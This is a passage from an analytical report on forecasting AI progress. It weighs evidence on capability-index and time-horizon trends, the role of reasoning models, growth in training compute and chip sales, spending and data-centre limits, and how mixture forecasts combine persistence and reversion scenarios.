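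The slopes in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, converted into ECI points, are about 8.4 and 16.4 a year, close to Epoch AI's first estimate. This agreement adds little evidence because both used much the same data and method. The paper's threshold for detecting an acceleration was a ratio of 2 between the slopes, and its own estimate fell just short. The method also found an acceleration in 38% of artificial data sets that contained none.

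METR's evidence is more independent, since it comes from different tasks, though many of the AI models are the same. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original study tentatively suggested a doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points. The January 2026 update put the doubling time at about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

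The forecasting record weakly supports the same conclusion. *Rosetta Stone* extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and compared the forecast with the following year's results. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the paper deliberately used the least favourable date, just before the first reasoning models, and reasoning models set all the later records in the comparison. This gives some support to extrapolating a year ahead.

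### Was it the reasoning models?

The estimated bend is in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI's 90% range also ends slightly before their release. This is partly because the two fitted lines had to meet. If reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper slope in September 2024, a fit that allows no jump has to start the steeper line earlier to reach the new level. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. An estimated bend in spring 2024 is therefore compatible with a real break in September.

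But non-reasoning models seem to have sped up as well. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points in February 2024, almost a year after GPT-4's release. Over the next twelve months, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines these slow and fast periods, and it depends heavily on GPT-4, whose score has a 90% interval nine points wide. Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning line rises by about 10.8 points a year and the slope ratio drops from 2.2 to 1.3, so much of the apparent break depends on one old model. The 1.3 is probably too low, because leaving out GPT-4 starts the line at the end of the slow period.

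Time horizons fit the reasoning explanation better. In Epoch AI's list of horizons from METR's earlier task suite, the record for non-reasoning models doubled about every 8 months from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about every 6.4 months if measured from the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The record for reasoning models doubled about every 4 months from o1-preview to GPT-5, which is faster than either figure.

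The label "reasoning" covers several changes. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months, developers also began using much more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them. The capability data can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Eight curves compared by their forecasts

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well each predicted later data, so that extra parameters gave no automatic advantage. It used expanding-window validation, which involves fitting every curve to four or five early observations, measuring the errors on later models, then adding one observation to the fitting data and repeating. Epoch AI chose errors over the next six months as its main criterion before seeing the results. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024.

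Three of the eight curves were made of straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from one only slightly steeper than a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and the programming index, which is based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2.

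Separate lines came first on the first three measures under four ways of preparing the data. One of these spread progress evenly between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The ranking below first place was less clear. Epoch AI also tested whether the winner changed when it dropped observations one at a time or a tenth of the days at a time. For any single measure, several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI gives no precise growth rate.

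WeirdML may be the exception because it tightly limits attempts and bans outside tools, conditions that developers' recent training has not focused on. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect, so the result isn't strong evidence that progress on such tasks stayed constant.

This comparison has limits as a guide to forecasting. Its many test windows overlap, and the period from June 2024 to the report contains fewer than four separate six-month stretches. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models until several existed. Finally, separate lines did better than steady growth and various kinds of smooth acceleration, but the report didn't test them against saturation, because none of its eight curves levels off under a ceiling and six can only go straight or accelerate.

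The eight curves also did not include a random walk. All are fixed functions of time or model type, and Epoch AI fitted them as if each model's deviation from its curve were independent of the others. The result therefore describes the shape of the trend and does not show whether a shock would last.

### Does the break survive if shocks are permanent?

Perron's problem is that an ignored break can make a trend look like a random walk. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a random walk's good and bad years accumulate into long stretches of fast or slow growth that can look like a break even if the drift never changes. The usual comparisons between a straight line and a bent one assume independent errors, so they find too many bends in a random walk.

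The uncertainty in the ECI's growth rate depends heavily on whether misses are independent or permanent. If they are independent, the growth rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 has a standard error of about 0.6. If every miss is a permanent shock, the shocks have a standard deviation of about 4 points a year, and the standard error of the growth rate rises to about 3. The slopes before and after the April 2024 bend differ by 7 points a year, with a standard error of about 4 if shocks are permanent. A gap of 1.7 standard errors is suggestive, but it would not convince a sceptic, particularly after a search for the best date.

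Epoch AI's bend analysis ended with models from late 2025, and later data strengthen the case. From Gemini 3 Pro that November to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the record rose by about 13 points in ten months, or 15.6 points a year. The slope fitted after the bend was 15.5 points a year, while the earlier slope would have given a gain of only 7 points over the ten months. Nobody could have chosen the date of the bend to fit these results, because they came later. Together with METR's separate evidence and the arrival of a new training method at about the time of the bend, they make a lasting rise in the drift much more likely than a run of luck. All these ECI slopes come from the older version of the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a move to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026.

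### Will the faster growth revert?

A forecaster can know that the drift rose without knowing how long it will stay high. Estimating how quickly fast growth fades would require seeing growth speed up and slow down several times. The public record contains one clear change of pace, or two if the acceleration reported at Anthropic since October 2025 proves real, and neither episode is over yet.

The record rose by 13.4 points in the year to September 2025 and by about 16 in the year to September 2026, whereas under gradual reversion the second gain should have been smaller than the first. If 70% of the first year's excess over the old rate of 6 points had persisted, the second gain would have been about 11 points. But with permanent shocks of about 4 points a year, the actual gain is only a little more than one standard deviation above that.

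The evidence on sudden reversion is weaker still. If fast growth has a 10% chance of ending each year, it has an 81% chance of lasting two years. If the yearly chance is 30%, it has a 49% chance of lasting that long. Two years of fast growth are therefore only 1.7 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Yet the chance that growth stays fast for five more years, to 2031, is 59% at the lower rate and 17% at the higher.

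The trend can also look different at different reliability thresholds. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* suggested that horizons at 80% reliability had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and then returned to their earlier slope after o3, at a higher level, which is what rate reversion would look like. The 50% horizons, from the same runs of the same models, showed no comparable slowdown. Another reader replied that Claude Opus 4.6 lay close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. With only a few recent models, the difference could be a real slowdown in reliable performance or noise in the 50% estimates.

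Fitting smooth curves to the faster period doesn't help either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that its four paths fitted about equally well even after it added the older models, whose results put a visible kink in the record. With only METR's newer task suite, a straight path for ability reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and an accelerating path in November 2027. The paper also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and its estimate of that date stayed close to the one assumed at the start. In all these cases, the forecaster's assumptions largely determine the long-range forecast.

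## Compute: has growth already slowed?

Compute helps drive capability growth, so it might show how long fast growth will last, which capability scores alone can't. The record of training compute goes back to the 1950s, and further growth needs chips, power and money, whose limits analysts can estimate. If capability growth slows only after compute growth does, a slowdown in compute would be an early warning.

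The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2023. This is one of at least four quantities that people call "compute", and they have grown at very different rates.

| Quantity | Latest growth | Has it slowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | No new record from Grok 4 (July 2025) to July 2026 | Perhaps, but developers keep the figures secret |
| Typical frontier models | Fivefold a year since 2020 | Unclear, because recent estimates may be too high |
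| Chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Yes |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 | Not yet |

### Earlier changes of pace

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covers more than 120 milestone models. It estimates that training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning, close to Moore's law, and about every 6 months afterward, with the change coming some time between 2010 and 2012. In 2018, OpenAI researchers had estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months for the faster period, from only about 15 models. The larger dataset therefore lowered the estimate of growth from more than elevenfold a year to fourfold, even though growth itself had not slowed.

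The 2022 study also suggested a slowdown. Starting in 2015 or 2016, large companies trained some models with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as others of the same year, and compute for these large models seemed to double only every 10 months, or grow 2.3-fold a year. The slower rate did not last, and Epoch AI now estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. The study said it was unclear which models counted as large-scale, so the apparent jump and slower growth may have come partly from how it chose them.

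### Training runs are getting harder to see

Training Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If the record had grown fivefold over the next year, it would have reached $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, but Epoch AI knew of no run that large in July 2026. Either nobody had done one, or somebody had and didn't publish the figure.

OpenAI, at least, had a reason to stop making each model much larger. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than the about $10^{27}$ FLOP needed to continue that pattern. A few months earlier, the very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed, and an Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If that is right, OpenAI paused scaling because it saw better uses for its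 compute, and the pause doesn't show that chips had run short.

The most important new evidence comes from Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discloses that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that public estimates have typically been too high. Willison (2025) published Anthropic's correction of an earlier overestimate, which said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

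An error of this kind could hide a slowdown. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* repeats a guess that Claude Mythos took about $10^{27}$ FLOP, and notes that the long-run trend predicts about the same figure for a model of that date. Kaplan's statement covers most of the 2026 models, but may not cover Mythos. Still, a frontier model from spring 2026 with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP would be at least ten times below the trend, or about 1.4 years behind it.

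Such a gap has little effect on a long-run average. Epoch AI reports that the compute of the five largest models at each date has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If the newest estimates were ten times too high, true growth would be 1,000-fold, or 3.2-fold a year over six years instead of 4.6-fold. But if the whole error had built up in the last two years, growth in those years would have been only about 1.5-fold a year. The fivefold average is therefore good evidence about growth in the early 2020s but much weaker evidence about growth in 2026.

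### Chips sold and the capacity to run models

Analysts can check chip sales against company accounts, so these estimates are less of a guess. Growth slowed sharply after 2023, from about sixfold a year (0.78 orders of magnitude) to 2.5-fold (0.40), a slope ratio of about a half. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. It may be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Another supplier, Broadcom, was still speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

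Growth in the total stock of chips follows growth in sales with a delay. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. In the year to mid-2026, it grew 2.6-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

The capacity to run AI agents grew much faster over the same year. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the index Epoch AI used to measure it. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) of earlier context in memory and about 1,000 new ones. Such work depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips, and Nvidia improved both. One of its GB300 chips counts as eight H200s in the index, a much bigger advantage than it has in raw arithmetic.

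The 90% interval for this growth runs from 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold, but it doesn't account for software that fails to use the hardware fully. In a check with a real model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the estimated growth rate doesn't change. If only Nvidia's newest generation falls short, true growth could be as low as about threefold.

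Growth in this capacity will almost certainly slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if additions grow only 3.3-fold. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller gain, about 2.2-fold per chip instead of eightfold.

### Which of these is rate reversion?

Chip sales fit the description well. The industry kept the extra production it built up in 2023, and growth then fell to a rate that looks normal. The performance of leading AI supercomputers had also been doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT, looks like the exception. But Epoch AI's sales data begin only in 2022, too late to confirm what the normal rate was.

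All four quantities, even chip sales, are still growing far faster than the pace from before deep learning, about 1.5-fold a year. A forecaster who cites them as evidence of reversion should therefore use 2.5-fold as the slower rate unless there is a separate reason to expect 1.5-fold.

Growth in the compute used for training runs may have slowed, but it is too early to call this reversion. Developers moved compute from ever larger pretraining runs into reinforcement learning, experiments and serving users, and they could move it back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic also deliberately delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, but objects that no outsider can check either date. At fivefold growth a year, a six-week delay leaves compute only a factor of 1.2 below trend, but several such delays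 would look like a physical limit on a chart.

### What forces growth to slow

Money is the most general limit on compute growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023. If the total computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, spending on them must be growing about 1.7-fold. That agrees with Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in February 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, or about 1.6-fold a year.

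The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that four of those companies (Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft) would spend about \$600 billion in 2026. The firm's founder, Patel, discusses the limits on compute in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. At 1.6-fold annual growth, the four companies' spending would pass \$6 trillion in five years, about a twentieth of today's world output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same pace.

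If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve. At 49% a year, it would double every 20 months, the same rate as before deep learning. A forecaster therefore has a reason to use the old rate as the long-run rate, as Epoch AI's 2022 projection did, but only for a period when spending has stopped growing.

Individual developers are growing faster than the industry, so they can't sustain their present pace for as long. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent \$433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would raise its spending from \$40 billion a year to \$640 billion, more than the four cloud companies' combined forecast for 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use started at a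 quarter of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of it in a little over three years.

The main bottleneck in chip production changes over time. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit. Patel expects the main bottleneck by 2030 to be the supply of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, and doesn't expect power in the United States to be a problem. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly as much as a million US homes, takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 is already visible in plans and on building sites.

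These plans suggest that the size of the largest data centre will grow somewhat more slowly. According to Epoch AI, that record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that size first, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months.

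Training time is also limited. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that training compute for frontier models had grown 4.8-fold a year, but would have grown only 3.2-fold if every run had lasted one year. The two trend lines meet in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. If runs can't last longer than a year, growth would drop to the slower rate after that date. A three-year limit would move the date to 2031, while the six-month limit in Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario would bring it forward to about mid-2027. These dates assume that runs keep getting longer until they reach the limit, but competition between developers favours shorter runs, which would make growth slow earlier and more gradually.

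### A model that ties time horizons to compute

A limit on compute would matter for capability forecasts only if capabilities depend on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer the most explicit model of that dependence. They start from *effective compute*, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by $A$, the efficiency of the algorithms. If $A$ doubles, a developer gets the same result from half the compute. The time horizon depends only on the product:

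$$Y = F(AC)$$

Write $g$ for the growth rate of each quantity, meaning the yearly rise in its natural logarithm. Then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more compute with the same algorithms. Their estimate is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

Next they need a rule for how algorithms improve. They borrow one from the economics of research, in which the input is experimental compute $E$, the computing power researchers use to test ideas:

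$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The constant $\beta$ is positive, which makes each further percentage gain harder than the last, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. If developers also keep the same split between training and experiments, both grow at the rate $g$ of total research compute, and

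$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

The growth rate of the time horizon is thus proportional to that of research compute, so if one halves, the other does too. The paper uses a $\lambda/\beta$ of 0.95, taken from earlier work on OpenAI, which gives a multiplier of about 0.89. Fourfold annual growth in research compute then implies a horizon that doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR had measured for 2019–2025.

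Proportionality requires $\varepsilon$ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does from two roughly straight lines, for OpenAI's compute and for the time horizon, and test this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share algorithms but differ in size. A single slope for log horizon against log compute explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had split compute between model size and data. However, the slope flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, which is reasonable given that it covers only two families.

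The strongest assumption is that research depends on compute alone, which rules out any speed-up from AI systems doing the research. Adding human researchers to the model, whose number at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year, makes little difference. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its usual rate until 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, AI reaches 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. If returns to compute diminish, and the flattening at the top may be a sign that they do, one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

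### The model against the record of 2026

GPT-6 Astra reached one-week tasks in METR's November 2026 results, earlier than forecast. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR found, one-month tasks would follow around the middle of 2027. This pace counts against the paper's fixed multiplier of 0.89, though it doesn't refute the forecast of a slowdown, because compute hasn't slowed yet in the paper's scenario. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which should have kept the doubling time near seven months. With the same multiplier, a doubling time of 3.6 months would need research compute to grow about 13-fold a year, and no published estimate is near that rate.

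The chip data fit the idea of an early warning even worse. Growth in chip sales dropped after 2023, but Epoch AI dates the 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024. The usual delay for installation and training doesn't easily explain this. If chips bought in 2023 produced the better models of 2024, slower sales growth in 2024 should have held back capabilities in 2025 or 2026, but the ECI rose at least as fast in the year to September 2026 as in the year before. Leading developers avoided the slowdown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, so chip sales were a poor guide to their research compute.

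Most of the rest seems to have come from better methods. Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. The evidence includes *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before developers apply reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, lists this loss for several OpenAI models, with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

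| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while pretraining loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost equal loss. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining scale would have missed most of that period's progress.

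Pretraining itself then sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures back to GPT-3.5, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a bent line to them. In that fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The data cover only 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase, so the exact ratio may not hold for other text. OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Compute therefore probably contributed to the gains of 2026, through investments that began years earlier.

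### How far algorithms can offset slower compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold from time horizons, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. On either central estimate, algorithms add about as much to effective compute each year as extra hardware does. Putting the horizon growth of 2026 into the same formula, with fourfold growth in compute, gives an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year. This is probably not a true measure of efficiency, because the formula uses an $\varepsilon$ estimated from models without reasoning training and probably no longer fits.

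The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on whether algorithmic progress would slow too. The table starts from a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. In the middle column, algorithms improve sixfold a year regardless of how fast compute grows. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

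| Growth in the developer's compute | Doubling time if algorithms are unaffected | Doubling time if algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.5-fold a year (as for chip sales) | 4.2 months | 5.5 months |
| 1.5-fold a year (better chips, no more spending) | 5.2 months | 12.6 months |

Kaplan's post contains an argument for the last column. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. If researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, slower compute growth would eventually slow algorithmic progress too. Part of the effect in the last column would also be delayed, because developers can protect experiments for a while by training smaller models or serving fewer users. AI systems that take over part of the research could counteract the slowdown by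 getting more out of each experiment.

A slowdown in chip sales is therefore a weak early warning, and it has already produced one false alarm. Growth in research compute at the leading developers would be a better one, but outsiders can only estimate it roughly from company spending and data centres under construction. That growth has stayed near fourfold a year since 2024, so there hasn't yet been a case that could show which column is more accurate.

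## Mixture forecasts: combining persistence and reversion

A forecaster who can't tell whether fast growth will last can use a mixture forecast, which takes a weighted average of the probability distributions from several models. Statisticians call this *linear pooling*. Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute used this method to combine three views of how long fast growth would last, and enough time has passed to check its earliest figures.

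### Epoch AI's projection of 2022

The three scenarios differ mainly in how quickly computing gets cheaper, since that limits growth once spending levels off.

| Scenario | Time for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | almost none | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 20% |
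| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 5% |

Each scenario is a spread of possible reversion dates around the figure in the table. The researchers used their best guesses for the weights and published their code so that readers could try others. Without weights, scenarios can only illustrate what might happen. Epoch AI later used a conservative and an aggressive scenario this way when projecting how many models would pass various compute thresholds.

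In each simulated future, the growth rate slides from the fast rate to the slow one:

$$g^*(t) = g_{\text{fast}}^{\,w(t)}\; g_{\text{slow}}^{\,1-w(t)}, \qquad w(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-2022)^2}{2\,(R-2022)^2}\right)$$

$R$ is the reversion date, and $w(t)$, the weight on the fast rate in year $t$, starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0. The fast rate (a doubling about every 6 months) comes from a regression on models since 2010. For the slow rate (a doubling about every 20 months), the researchers averaged their own estimate from older models with the usual figure for Moore's law, which they considered better established.

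The weight $w(t)$ is described as equal to one half at the reversion date, but the published formula gives $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61. Compute therefore doubles every 9.6 months at that date, rather than every 11 months as it would with a weight of one half. The weight takes 1.18 times as long to fall to one half as it does to reach the reversion date, so with a reversion date of 2030 it gets there in mid-2031. Growth also starts to slow well before the reversion date. With $R$ at 2030, the doubling time has already lengthened to about 7 months by 2026.

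The researchers simulated 10,000 paths. For each path, they re-estimated both growth rates from a random resample of the data and drew a reversion date from the mixture.

| Year | Median for the largest training run, FLOP | Range | Width of range, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10^{25.90}$ | $10^{25.33}$ to $10^{26.14}$ | 0.81 |
| 2030 | $10^{28.67}$ | $10^{26.71}$ to $10^{29.47}$ | 2.76 |
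| 2040 | $10^{32.42}$ | $10^{29.27}$ to $10^{34.71}$ | 5.44 |

These figures don't quite follow from the formula. With a reversion date of 2030, the formula's yearly growth adds up to 2.3 orders of magnitude from 2025 to 2030, but the median in the table rises by 2.8. In the 2070s the published median is still growing by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, when the slow rate should be about 0.18. The simulated growth therefore stayed faster than the written description implies, so the code is a better starting point for anyone reusing the projection.

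### The projection against the largest training runs

The largest run in Epoch AI's current data, Grok 4, used about $10^{26.7}$ FLOP, 3.6 times the top of the 2025 range. This looks like a clear miss, since the range was meant to cover nearly all simulated outcomes, though the researchers called their figures projections of past trends, not their best guess about the future.

Part of the miss comes from the date. The table gives one figure for the whole of 2025, and Grok 4 came out in July. If the row refers to the start of the year, it should be compared with the record at the end of 2024. In Epoch AI's list of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, that record was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's $5 \times 10^{25}$, which is inside the range and a little below the median. Moving the range forward to July raises its top to about $3.2 \times 10^{26}$, which Grok 4 still exceeds, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of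 3.6.

The rest depends on xAI, whose Grok 3, released in February 2025, took an estimated $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Among other companies' models up to mid-2025 with compute estimates, the largest are Claude Opus 4 at $1.5 \times 10^{26}$, which Epoch AI labels speculative, and GPT-4.5 at $6.4 \times 10^{25}$. The Claude figure may well be too high, since IT之家 reports Kaplan as saying that many of Anthropic's 2026 models used far less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Without xAI, the projection would have looked good. The xAI figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate on what was known about Grok 3 and on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

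Grok 4 fell outside the forecast range because all three scenarios follow smooth curves with no yearly shocks, so they don't allow for a company suddenly building a much larger cluster than anyone else. The scenario weights can't be the cause, because the published formula puts the scenarios' central paths within about 10% of one another in 2025. Yearly shocks of 0.2 orders of magnitude would have roughly doubled the width of the range by mid-2025 and brought Grok 4 inside it. Shocks of that size are modest, since they are a third of the drift, while the typical shock in the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied was three quarters of the drift.

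The projection also had no scenario in which growth sped up. Fast growth could continue or fade, which is why the 2025 range extends 0.57 orders of magnitude below the median but only 0.24 above it. Epoch AI now puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, compared with the fourfold that the projection assumed. Over three and a half years the difference is a factor of 2.2, which accounts for most of the gap between Grok 4 and the median path. (The fivefold estimate includes the xAI models, so it isn't an independent explanation.)

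Later data are closer to the median forecast. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates nearly $10^{27}$ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. Interpolating the table to September 2026 gives a median of about $7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The largest run was three times the median in July 2025 and at most 1.4 times the median 14 months later. On the same interpolation, the median passes $10^{27}$ FLOP around the end of 2026. The forecasting question about that threshold in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) closes in June 2027.

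None of this tests the mixture itself. The weights were meant to describe the 2030s.

### Where the width of a mixture comes from

Suppose model $i$ has weight $w_i$ and predicts a mean of $m_i$ with standard deviation $s_i$. The mean of the mixture is $M = \sum w_i m_i$. The distance from $M$ to the outcome is the distance from $M$ to the model's own mean plus the distance from there to the outcome. When these are squared and averaged, the cross term disappears, because within each model the outcome is as far above the mean as below it on average. That leaves

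$$\text{variance} = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i s_i^2}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i (m_i - M)^2}_{\text{between models}}$$

The first part is the uncertainty a forecaster would have even after learning which model was right. The second is disagreement between the models.

In the five-year compute example, growth that reverts gradually adds 1.82 orders of magnitude (66-fold), and growth that persists adds 3.27 (1,850-fold). Suppose each model has a weight of one half and a standard deviation of 0.4, roughly the effect of yearly shocks of 0.2 over five years. The variance within models is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The means are 1.45 apart, so each is 0.725 from their midpoint, and the variance between models is $0.725^2 = 0.53$. The total variance is 0.69, which gives a standard deviation of 0.83. More than three quarters of the variance comes from not knowing which model is right, so refining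 either model would hardly narrow the forecast.

The mixture's mean is 2.55 orders of magnitude, or about 350-fold growth, which is far from either model's forecast. The distribution has a peak at each forecast and a dip between them, where the mean lies. (With equal weights and equal spreads, two peaks appear whenever the models' means are more than two standard deviations apart.) The chance of ending within a factor of two of the mean is 14%, compared with about 55% for ending within a factor of two of either peak. A forecaster who reported only "350-fold, with a standard deviation of 0.83" would lead readers to assume a single peak and a 28% chance of ending within a factor of two of the mean. Reporting both peaks and the 95% range, about 15-fold to 8,500-fold, is more useful.

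In the 2022 projection, the scenarios overlap much more. Under the published formula, their central paths span about 0.5 orders of magnitude in 2030 and 2.5 in 2040. If each published range is about four standard deviations wide, disagreement between scenarios accounts for only about 6% of the variance in 2030 and a quarter in 2040. The rest comes from uncertain growth rates and the spread of dates within each scenario. Changing the scenario weights would therefore affect the forecast less than one might expect from their prominence.

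Averaging growth rates, rather than mixing the forecasts based on them, can remove the disagreement from the result. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, needed a growth rate for the total compute used for AI. One source implied 3.4-fold a year and historical data implied 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, arrived at 4.1-fold, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical rate is more than four standard deviations above that average, so it has almost no probability in the forecast despite receiving a quarter of the weight. Over four years, 4.1-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 280. A mixture would instead give a 75% chance of growth near 130-fold and a 25% chance of growth near 1,600-fold. Averaging makes sense if both sources are imperfect measurements of one rate that lies somewhere in between,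 but not if they describe two different futures. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that their weighting is subjective and show results for other weightings.

### How far one year of data moves the weights

The weights shouldn't stay fixed as data come in. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With normally distributed shocks of standard deviation $\sigma$ and an observed growth of $x$, the odds of reversion against persistence are multiplied by

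$$\exp\left(\frac{(x-m_P)^2 - (x-m_R)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

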